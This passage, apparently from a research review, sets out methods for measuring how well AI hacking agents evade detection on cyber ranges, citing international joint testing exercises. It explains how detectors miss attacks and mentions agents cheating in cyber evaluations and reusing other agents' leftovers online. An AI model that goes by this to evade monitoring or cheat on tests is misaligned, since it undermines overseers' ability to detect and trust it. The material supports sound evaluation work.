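In the example, dividing 18.2% by 0.607 gives the original 30%. The correction assumes all runs are equally long and false alarms are unrelated to what the agent does. It also can't identify which runs were really undetected, so tracing is better.

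### Which alerts should count?

Many evaluators would ignore low-severity alerts, since a busy defender might too. If the extra rules in B are all marked "low", and only those rules flagged the four additional runs, then counting only alerts of medium severity or above raises B's score from 10% to 30%, matching A's.

But severity labels are much more informative in some stacks than in others. Uetz and colleagues measured how well the label alone separates true alerts from false ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. Wazuh's labels scored 0.99 in the small-company simulation, but the labels scored 0.50 in a real corporation's network where the researchers staged an attack. The same severity cut-off would remove mostly false alarms in the simulation but do no better than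 discarding alerts at random in the corporation.

Counting alerts doesn't solve the problem. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, tested products from eleven security vendors against the same two emulated attack groups. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, a review by the market research firm Forrester, reports that some vendors' products raised only a handful of alerts per scenario, while others raised hundreds, many of low or medium severity. According to Forrester, the quiet products weren't necessarily detecting less, because they grouped related alerts into single cases. A scoring rule that required three separate alerts would wrongly treat such products as weak. MITRE also ran a test with only harmless activity, in which three vendors' products blocked something they should have allowed.

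Evaluators also have to decide when to stop counting alerts. Suppose that in two of the six runs flagged by both rule sets, the first alert comes after the agent has read the file. If only alerts before the file is read count, the score becomes 8/20, or 40%, under A and 4/20, or 20%, under B. This cutoff is right for measuring whether the defence could have prevented the theft, but later alerts should also count when measuring whether the company would ever learn of it.

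Detection stacks combine separate alerts into a stronger signal over their own time windows. One method that Uetz and colleagues tested ranks an alert higher when many different rules fire on the same machine around the same time. For the eight-day attack, it scored 0.49 with a one-minute window, which is no better than chance, and 0.99 with a one-day window. Some of their windows also included later alerts. When they allowed only earlier alerts, the average score of this method and a similar one fell from 0.79 to 0.70. An evaluator scoring saved telemetry could make the same mistake and credit a detector with information that no live defender would have had.

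A defender can also detect an attack without stopping it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compared two AI defenders on a simulated enterprise network. The smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, but it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Opus 4.6 reduced that number by 45%. The smaller model therefore ranks first by detection time but clearly second by damage.

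An evaluator can also let actions proceed after a defence detects them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a live organisation's network. The IT team knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that it would normally have blocked. Success in that test therefore doesn't show that the agents would have got past the organisation's usual defences.

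When a defender does respond, dividing by successes can give absurd results. Suppose a security team had acted on all of rule set B's alerts and stopped the agent in those ten runs before it reached the file. The agent would have succeeded only twice, both times undetected. Its score would still be 2/20, or 10%, over all runs, but 2/2, or 100%, over successes. The agent would appear perfectly stealthy even though the defence had become far more effective. This is a strong reason to use all valid runs as the denominator.

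### How much of a difference is chance?

Even with the rules settled, 20 runs are a small sample. Another 20 with the same agent and rule set would probably give a somewhat different score, because AI agents don't act identically every time. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

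Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 15% to 52% for 6 undetected successes in 20 runs, and from about 3% to 30% for 2 in 20.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable for samples this small. For 2 in 20, it gives a range from −3% to 23%. For 0 in 20, it gives 0% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval extends to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against such approximations in AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points because the error bars are usually much too small.

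Comparing two agents takes more runs than most evaluators have made. Suppose one agent's true undetected success rate is 30% and another's is 50%. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs this many runs per agent:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.3, *p*₂ = 0.5 and their average *p̄* = 0.4, this comes to about 93 runs per agent. With 20 runs per agent, the chance of detecting the difference is only about one in four. Larger samples are expensive when attacks are long. A median GPT-6 Astra solve on Zero Energy cost $429, so 93 runs at that price would cost about $40,000 per agent.

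Rankings can be uncertain even with far more data. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a comparison of nine language models on MMLU, a large general-knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Rule sets A and B scored the same 20 attacks, so any luck in how the agent behaved affected both. Their overlapping intervals therefore don't mean that the rule sets might be equally strict. On these runs, B caught four successes that A missed, and that count has no sampling error. Uncertainty arises only when the evaluator wants to predict the difference on future runs.

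A paired comparison uses the difference between each run's scores under the two rule sets. In the example, the standard error of the 20-point difference is 12.2 points if the evaluator wrongly treats the scores as coming from separate runs, and 8.9 points if it pairs them. Pairing reduces the standard error here almost as much as doubling the number of runs would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models, using the difference between their scores on each question. Two intrusion agents can't share a run, but an evaluator can pair their scores by scenario if both attempt the same set.

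For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test as the paired method. It uses only the runs on which the two scores disagree and checks whether the disagreements favour one side more often than chance would explain. In the example, all four disagreements go the same way, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Six disagreements, all in one direction, would bring the p-value below that threshold.

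McNemar's test suits rule sets from two different vendors, where either set could be stricter. It is less useful for A and B because B contains all of A's rules and so can't detect fewer runs. It is better to report the share of runs that were undetected successes under A but detected under B, which is 4/20, or 20%, with a Wilson interval from 8% to 42%.

All these calculations assume that runs are independent, but the runs may not be. Runs on the same range tend to turn out alike, so ten attempts on each of two ranges give an evaluator less information than one attempt on each of 20 ranges. If the correlation between runs on the same range is 0.2, the 20 runs on two ranges provide as much information as roughly seven independent runs (20 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)). Ignoring this correlation makes the error bars too narrow.

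Detectors can also vary between runs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests tools that look for unauthorised AI agents on company computers, running each episode five times and scoring the majority outcome. One tool, Agent Detector, made two of its detections in only three of the five runs. Majority scoring counted both as full detections, while scoring every run separately would have given each a detection rate of 60%.

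## What have national institutes tested and agreed together?

National institutes could agree on rule sets and qualifying alerts through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run hacking agents from a shared starting point, measured how the agents' settings affect the results, and written common guidance. They do not appear to have published a joint test of detection.

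### From safety institutes to a measurement network

The American institute now called CAISI founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members confirmed a new name and mandate, the latter centred on measurement, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports. Britain became the Network's coordinator. Several members call their institutes AISIs, so Network documents refer to the British one as UK AISI.

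According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and give uncertainty estimates.

The joint exercises began before the name change. The first took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and the second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third exercise tested agents. Members published its main results in July 2025, when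 they met in Vancouver, and the full report in January 2026.

One strand of the third exercise, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested AI models as judges of what agents do, which is how StealthBench scores stealth, though it didn't involve network attacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, reports that one judge disagreed with human annotators on about 23% of verdicts and the other on about 28%. When they disagreed, the judges were usually more lenient. The annotators could consult the judges' verdicts, which may have raised agreement. The judges were older models than StealthBench's and had different instructions, so these disagreement rates don't directly apply to StealthBench.

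### A common baseline for hacking agents

UK AISI led the cyber strand and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia. They tested two openly released models, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls Model E and Model F. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The institutes used two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench and Intercode. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and CAISI wrote the version they used. Intercode has 79 tasks and proved much easier.

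All three began with the same settings. Each model made ten attempts at every task, or 1,190 attempts in all, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.) The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Baseline | Values tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |
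| Token limit | 2.5 million | 5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Standard instructions | Two versions with extra guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Bash (a command line) and Python | One of the two removed | No significant effect |

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. The analysts found this using a hierarchical statistical model, which estimates each setting's effect while accounting for differences in task difficulty.

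### What the settings changed besides success

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next token. If the model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the probability of picking it at temperature *T* is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

When a model samples between two possible next tokens whose logits differ by 2, it produces the less likely one about 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.55 and 15% of the time at 1.15. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, and the number of distinct commands and pieces of code it sent to its tools rose by about 142%.

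Temperature hardly affected Model F, possibly because the institutes had restricted it to the 64 most likely tokens, with a further cut-off that dropped the least likely 5% of the probability. Model E could pick any token. The same temperature therefore allowed the two models different amounts of randomness, so evaluators who agree only on temperature may still be testing agents that differ in how random they are.

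The published conclusions swap the two models. The report's key findings and UK AISI's summary both say that Model F's accuracy fell with temperature. The statistical model, the temperature analysis and the count of distinct commands all indicate that it was Model E's, so anyone who set up a test from the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

Removing a tool had little effect on the agents' success but changed their behaviour considerably. The institutes removed direct access to Bash or Python but left both programs installed, and the agents usually found a way to run one through the other. Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Two evaluators who gave an agent different tools could therefore report similar success rates for runs with very different amounts of activity. In a stealth test, the detection stack monitors this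 activity, so the choice of tools could have a large effect on detection even if it barely affects success.

The results for different prompts were similar. Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts with the standard instructions, and 62.0% and 62.8% with the two variants. Model F solved 56.5% with the standard instructions, and 55.6% and 50.8% with the variants. The statistical model showed no significant effect, but drops of this size would matter when comparing two agents that score within a few points of each other.

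Failed attempts also typically lasted three to fifteen times as long as successful ones. In the baseline for the prompt comparison, failed attempts averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. If the same held on a monitored range, most of the telemetry would come from failed attempts. An overall detection rate would then mainly describe those attempts, so evaluators would need to report the detection rate for successful attempts separately.

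The two models also failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed baseline attempts, compared with fewer than 10% for Model E. Model E more often got stuck, making exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, compared with 12.4% for Model F. Both kinds of failure score zero on a capture-the-flag task, but an agent that keeps trying might set off far more alerts than one that quits.

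### Faults, repeats and wide intervals

Problems with the tests caused some of the agents' failures. One Intercode task required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, although people could open it in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that task all ten times. Another task's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

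The analysts searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout" to estimate how common such problems were. They found signs of a fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A matching phrase doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure, and Seah and colleagues note that the agents could still have solved these tasks by other routes.

Excluding these attempts could nearly erase the difference between the models. In the prompt comparison, Model E had a success rate of 67.5% and Model F 56.5%. If those rates also held in the runs that the analysts searched, excluding every failure with a suspected fault would raise them to about 70% and 68%, shrinking the gap from eleven points to two. That rule would be too generous, because it removes faulty runs only when the agent failed. Excluding a broken task altogether, including any successes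 on it, would be fairer.

Stealth tests can also overstate an agent's stealth. If a sensor stops recording halfway through a run, no alert appears. Before counting a run as valid, an evaluator therefore has to check that both the range and the detection stack were working.

Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. A likely reason is that repeats reduce only one source of uncertainty. For a benchmark of *m* tasks with *k* attempts at each:

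standard error² = (variance between tasks ÷ m) + (average variance within tasks ÷ mk)

Doubling *k* halves only the second term. With 79 tasks and a variance of 0.12 for each source, going from five attempts per task to ten lowers the standard error only from 4.3 to 4.1 percentage points.

Five attempts would be far too few for a stealth test on a single range, though, because there are no other tasks to average over. The intervals were wide even in the joint exercise, especially after the analysts divided the data by temperature, tools or prompt. The exercise covered only two models and two alternative prompts, so a finding of no significant effect is weak evidence that a setting never matters.

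Seah and colleagues also suggest that future exercises could use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, so a second try was often worth having. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Pass@k suits a puzzle that the agent can retry freely. On a defended network, a failed attempt might alert the security team and make later attempts less likely to succeed. A stealth version of pass@k would have to end the series of attempts at the first detection.

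The exercise tested agreement on the agent's settings. It had no detection stack, so it could not show whether the institutes would agree about detection. It also did not measure how much a score depends on which institute runs the test, because the statistical model had terms for the benchmark, the task, the AI model and the settings, but none for the institute.

### Larger token budgets and stronger models

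The finding about token limits aged quickly. To see what smaller limits would have done, the analysts went back to the finished attempts and counted a success only if the agent had used no more than a given number of tokens:

success at limit t = (attempts that succeed within t tokens) ÷ (all attempts)

Both models improved little when given more than one million tokens. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model used the extra tokens unproductively. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might behave differently.

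In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and Irregular each ran their own private tasks with much larger token budgets. Models released from November 2025 onwards made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times.

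*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used the same kind of curve to study ten models on 71 of UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, meaning that they gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The agents in these tests learned whether each answer was correct and could keep trying, which made a large budget more useful. A real attacker may not get such clear feedback.

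The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. UK AISI measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases this length from about 2 hours to about 14 for the most capable models. The estimated rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher at the larger limit. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, twelve times the baseline in the joint exercise.

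Easy tasks hide the effect of the token budget. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow suite even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Two evaluators with very different budgets could therefore get the same score on simple tasks but widely different scores on a full cyber range.

In a stealth test, a larger token budget gives the agent more chances to succeed and the defences more chances to detect it. Suppose that 4 of 20 runs succeed within 10 million tokens, 3 of them undetected. With 50 million tokens, 10 of the 20 succeed, 5 of them undetected. The share of all runs that succeed undetected rises from 15% to 25%, while the share of successes that go undetected falls from 75% to 50%. From these results, one evaluator could correctly report that the larger budget made the agent more dangerous, and another that it made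 the agent easier to catch.

An evaluator with a passive detector could draw such a curve from saved runs by recording how many tokens the agent had used by the first qualifying alert and by the time it reached its objective. This assumes the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller limit. An agent that can see its limit might hurry, so the evaluator should test a few points on the curve with fresh runs.

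### A shared method for reading logs

British and American government researchers have also worked together on how to check a test after it has run. Staff of UK AISI, CAISI and the evaluation group METR co-wrote *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The paper advises evaluators to define the purpose of the analysis, organise the logs, explore them, sharpen the question, build a scanner, validate it, and analyse the results statistically. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to an AI judge.

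Their worked example begins with a surprisingly low score on Cybench. The researchers read some of the transcripts and saw agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A keyword search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals because the models worded them in many ways. The researchers then had an AI model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.

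A refusal would also distort a stealth test. An agent that declines to attack has an undetected success rate of zero, as an idle agent does, and that score does not measure how well it could hide if it cooperated.

Dubois and colleagues tell evaluators to check a scanner against human labels, including on transcripts it did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 40 of 400 transcripts as refusals, and human reviewers confirm 36, or 90% of its flags. If the reviewers also read 90 of the 360 unflagged transcripts and find 3 refusals, the scanner has probably missed about 12 in all, so it caught only 36 of roughly 48 refusals, or 75%. The researchers also advise repeating the validation whenever the AI model behind the scanner changes.

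A rule set needs the same kind of check because it also searches a large record for patterns and can miss things. But Dubois and colleagues cover the agent's side of the test, which consists of its prompts, responses, tool calls and tool outputs. Tracing alerts to the agent's actions also requires the defenders' telemetry, with synchronized clocks.

### The July 2026 guidance

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026 and presented it at a meeting in Seoul. The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers with software. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on automated benchmark tests.

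To make results comparable, it separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. If the aim is to compare prompts, everything else should stay fixed. This fits the joint exercise, in which the same temperature affected the two models differently.

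Flexible settings let an evaluator keep adjusting an agent until it happens to do well on the test. To prevent this, the Network recommends setting aside a few items for exploration, using 70–80% for tuning and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On Cybench, that would leave 8 to 12 of the 40 tasks for the final score. A single range can't be divided this way, because tuning an agent on the first half would expose it to the same computer network used in the second. Stealth evaluators would need one range for tuning and another for scoring, or would have to fix the agent's settings in advance.

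The Network also asks evaluators to label each version of a test and to record the exact code, the model version, the company that served the model and all relevant settings. They should keep full logs of the tested model and any AI judge, but don't necessarily have to publish them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) goes further and argues that developers and benchmark creators should release logs by default, with controls on who can see them. It acknowledges that some may object because of trade secrets, privacy and the risk that future models will learn the test.

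This guidance does not cover stealth tests because the Network excludes agentic evaluations. The Network notes that many of the practices also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for the added problems of scaffolds, agent reliability and test environment design. It also excludes red-team testing, meaning adversarial attempts to find weaknesses in an AI system. Security professionals often use "red-teaming" for simulated attacks on a company network as well, but that is a different activity.

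Even if evaluators voluntarily applied the guidance to stealth tests, they would still have to decide whether the detection stack counts as part of scoring. Its alerts help determine whether a run passes, so it could be considered part of the grader, and the rule of identical scoring would then require every evaluator to use the same stack. It could equally be considered part of the environment, like the servers and firewalls, and evaluators could then use different stacks. The guidance doesn't specify which reading is right, and the two lead to very different tests. UK AISI says Network members will next work on more best practices, particularly for agents.

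### Joint tests without defenders

UK AISI and CAISI's work on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the closest two institutes have come to a joint stealth test. NIST published the results on 23 July 2026 and updated them in August. The institutes ran the model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Kimi K3 finished the attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

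The test shows that the two institutes can use the same range, budget and measure of progress. But NIST reports a single set of results for both, so readers can't tell whether each institute would have reached the same score on its own. The institutes also tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but tested Kimi K3 with its own in place.

The range was undefended, as in UK AISI's earlier runs on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which shows only that its undetected success rate in those runs could have been at most 10%. As of August 2026, no published Network exercise or joint British and American test appears to have included defenders or scored alerts. UK AISI has checked which alerts its own cloud platform raised and has plans for defended ranges, but this is its own work rather than a joint effort.

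## Which parts of a test have to be fixed, and how?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* calls for identical grading but leaves open whether a detection stack is part of the grader. There is a good argument that it is. In a stealth test, the score for run *i* is:

yᵢ = gᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)

Here *g*ᵢ is 1 if the agent reaches its objective and *a*ᵢ is 1 if a qualifying alert occurs; otherwise each is 0. The undetected success rate is the average of *y*ᵢ over all valid runs. Two evaluators with different rule sets can get different values of *a*ᵢ from the same telemetry, so they are grading differently. The Network's rule would require them to use identical rule sets.

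Companies don't all have the same defences, so a score against one stack may describe little besides that stack. *ARENA* (2026), a proposed architecture for testing AI defenders, addresses a similar problem. Developers validate a defender on one range and deploy it elsewhere, and a description of an attack does not determine the network on which it will happen. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also finds that results for defenders that learn from simulated attacks "remain tied to specific scenarios and detector assumptions". If every evaluator adopted the same rule set and it had a blind spot, their results would agree but be wrong about the same agents.

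The objection is right about what a single stack can predict, but it doesn't justify letting every evaluator choose its own. Evaluators could instead agree on a panel of several stacks, fix each one, and report a separate score for each. In this invented example, two agents face the same three stacks:

| | Stack 1 | Stack 2 | Stack 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
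| Agent Y | 30% | 30% | 25% | 28% |

An evaluator with only stack 1 would call X the stealthier agent, while an evaluator with either of the others would choose Y. The averages are nearly equal, so they don't show this disagreement. If the stacks are passive, a panel also takes much less work than it seems to, because all three can score the same runs.

Some of the detection stack does belong to the environment, though, because it can affect the attack. A sensor may slow a machine down, and an active defender may lock an account the agent needs. A rule set applied to saved telemetry can affect only the score. Evaluators have to fix the whole stack, but they can rescore old runs if they change only the scoring, while a change to the environment usually requires new runs.

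### What to pin

| Component | What to fix and record | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine images | Fingerprint of each disk image, patch level, automatic updates off | New runs |
| Network layout | Routes, firewall rules and the agent's starting point | New runs |
| Background activity | User simulation software, its settings and its random seeds | New runs |
| Sensors | Version, settings and location of each | New runs |
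| Rule set | Exact version, thresholds, exclusions and severity cut-off | Re-scoring, if the detector is passive |
| AI defender | Model, prompt, tools, permissions and head start | New runs |
| Clock | Time source, simulated date and starting hour | New runs |
| Run length | Limits in hours, tokens and actions | New runs, unless the limit gets shorter |
| Agent | Model version, provider, scaffold, prompt and settings | New runs |
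| Internet access | None, approved sites only, or open | New runs |
| Model safeguards | Which filters are on or off | New runs |

A disk image is a saved copy of a machine. Its fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from the image's contents, and in practice any change to the image changes the hash. Evaluators should restore every machine from its image before each run, so that no agent benefits from what an earlier one left behind. This may not be enough if the agents have internet access. In its July 2026 evaluation, AISI found that some agents had used accounts and files that another agent left online, so those runs were not independent.

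Evaluators can also buy the same range. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios that the company hosts. AISI credits SpecterOps with designing and building ranges for its research on multi-step attacks. Buyers would still need a version number, because the company may change a scenario between orders.

Evaluators need to check the network layout as well as record it. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the agents skip a stage of the attack, and a diagram of the intended network would not have shown the error. Before the first run, a simple program can list every machine reachable from the agent's starting point and compare the list with the plan.

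Background activity is harder to repeat because the software that imitates staff makes random choices, such as when to open a file. The software generates those choices from a number called the random seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. If all 20 runs share one seed, though, the result describes a single working day, on which someone may mistype a password at a crucial moment. Fixing a list of 20 seeds and using the same list for every agent is better. Evaluators can then pair two agents' scores by seed, as they would by scenario. The match won't be perfect, since an agent that slows down a server also changes what the simulated staff can do.

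*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* varied user traffic, the attacker's strategy and the network layout to see how each affected its AI defenders. Five people with experience reading logs also did the same defensive task. All five had simulated users on the network, but three faced one attacker strategy and two faced another, so any difference between the two groups' results could be due to the strategy or the people.

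Detection can fail without any visible error. For example, if a sensor update renames a log field from "user" to "account", a rule that searches for "user" stops matching, and agents it would have caught look stealthier. Evaluators can catch this by triggering a harmless event that should always raise an alert, once before each run and once after it. If either alert is missing, the run is invalid.

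Evaluators need to specify the exact version of the rule set. For a public collection, this is the commit, which identifies one precise state of the files. Writing only "Sigma rules" is too vague, because maintainers have changed the logic of more than half the rules that Long and Evans traced. Evaluators also need to record local thresholds and exclusions, because these are often stored separately from the rules.

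"An AI defender" is an equally loose description. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested several defensive strategies of increasing sophistication, including one built around a chokepoint and one that worked machine by machine. Fixing the defender's model and prompt doesn't make it behave identically each time. The Network warns that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests on its servers. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs to measure the range of outcomes a pinned AI defender produces.

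Detection can depend on when a run starts and how long it lasts. Some rules treat a sign-in at 3 a.m. as more suspicious than one at noon, so two evaluators who start their runs at different simulated hours may get different alerts. Limits on the agent's effort don't fix the length of a run. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that runs AI agents on realistic ranges, allows 500 rounds and tells the agents to use as many as possible. If one model takes 20 seconds per round and another takes a minute, 500 rounds last under three hours for the first and over eight for the second. The slower model is therefore exposed to the defences for longer while taking the same number of actions.

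*AgentCyberRange* also shows how far evaluators can go in fixing the agent under test. It lists the scaffold version, model and provider for each of its six configurations. It identifies GPT-5.5 by a dated snapshot, a version the developer has frozen and labelled, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max only by name. For the three models with downloadable weights, it specifies those weights, but the benchmark accessed the models through commercial services. Anyone repeating the test would have to trust that each service ran the weights unaltered.

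The agent's instructions need a version label too. In some of AISI's July runs, a misconfigured prompt made it appear to the agent that the task couldn't be solved within the intended scope. According to a reader comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), AISI's technical report describes runs on the new range that received the old range's instructions. If so, a single version label covering the range and its prompt would have exposed the mismatch. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but did not explain how they could use the internet. When evaluators fix a prompt, they should therefore also fix the permissions in it.

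Evaluators disagree about whether to allow internet access. AISI allowed it so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. But agents may also look up answers online, and the Network suggests disabling access where it isn't essential. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, however, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that a benchmark has to come as close as possible to the actual threat. For comparisons, a saved copy of the tools and documents that agents are likely to need would be better than the live internet, which changes daily, because every agent would get the same material.

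Safeguards depend partly on the developer. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses evaluators' requests for reduced safeguards or internet access, and what monitoring and stopping rules it expects evaluators to have. An evaluator that wants the same conditions next year may therefore need the developer to agree again.

### What evaluators can't pin

Some commercial detectors run in the vendor's cloud and update automatically. The vendor may add rules or retrain a model without telling customers, who can't go back to an earlier version. The AI models behind the attacking agent and any AI defender can also change. The Network notes that a model provider may change its settings, introduce a software bug or store the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, any of which can alter the model's behaviour.

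Spreading each agent's runs evenly over the test period can at least keep such changes from favouring one agent. Suppose an evaluator makes two runs a day for 20 days, split equally between two equally stealthy agents, while a self-updating detector gets steadily stricter and lowers the undetected success rate by one percentage point a day. If agent A has the first ten days and agent B the last ten, A will appear ten points stealthier. If each agent has one run every day, the detector affects them equally and the false gap disappears.

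Evaluators can also check for changes directly by sending the same recorded attack events through the detector before and after a series of runs. If the detector flags 12 of 30 events in March and 17 in June, it has changed. Even if no verdict changes, the detector could still treat up to about 10% of such events differently (at 95% confidence, assuming the 30 events are a random sample). Some cloud products accept only live activity. For these, the evaluator can run a scripted attack, a fixed list of commands with no AI involved. A script also separates changes in the detector from changes in the AI model, since the model's provider can't affect the script.

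### Scoring saved runs again

Re-scoring means running stored telemetry through a different rule set and recalculating the result. It takes little besides computer time, whereas rerunning a long attack is expensive. The evaluator has to keep the raw telemetry, because a list of past alerts doesn't contain the events that the old rules ignored. A new rule also can't use information that no sensor recorded.

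The method assumes the attack would have gone the same way under the new rule set. This is reasonable if the detector is passive and the agent doesn't know which rules are in use. An agent that learned of a different detector might act differently, and the old telemetry would then no longer represent its behavior.

Active defenders affect some test results, but not the undetected success rate. Suppose an evaluator recorded runs with a passive detector and wants to know what that rate would have been if a security team had responded to every qualifying alert. It would be the same, because the team would have changed nothing before the first alert, and after it the run can't count as an undetected success. But the team might have stopped some attacks, so the overall success rate and the damage could be quite different. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to run their attacker on the same infrastructure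 both with and without defenders, because re-scoring the undefended runs could not have shown how many machines a defender would save.

Re-scoring is much less useful when the original runs had an active defender. In an invented series of 20 valid runs, the agent reaches its objective undetected in five, the defender responds to an alert and stops it in eight, and it fails without an alert in seven. The evaluator then re-scores the runs using only some of the original detection rules. In three of the eight stopped runs, this smaller rule set would not have raised an alert before the defender stepped in. Without that intervention, those three attacks might have succeeded undetected, failed, or set off a later alert. The undetected success rate under the smaller rule set could therefore be anywhere from 25% (5/20) to 40% (8/20), and only new runs can narrow that range.

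### How a pinned test ages

A test that never changes becomes a worse guide to current risk. After two years, its machines lack recent security patches and its rule set lacks recent detections, so an agent may succeed against it but fail against a company with up-to-date defenses. Newer models may also have learned about the range from published solutions. Once every good agent reaches the objective in every run, as the two newest did on Zero Energy, the success rate can no longer distinguish them, although the undetected success rate might.

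Evaluators then have to replace the test and label the new version clearly. The Network suggests semantic versioning, in which the first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. This needs adapting for stealth tests, because an edit as small as changing one threshold can greatly change the scores. A sensible rule would be to release a new major version whenever an edit changes which saved runs have a qualifying alert.

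To connect the old series to the new one, evaluators need an overlap period in which they run the same agents on both versions. One way to describe the link uses odds, the undetected success rate divided by the rate of all other outcomes:

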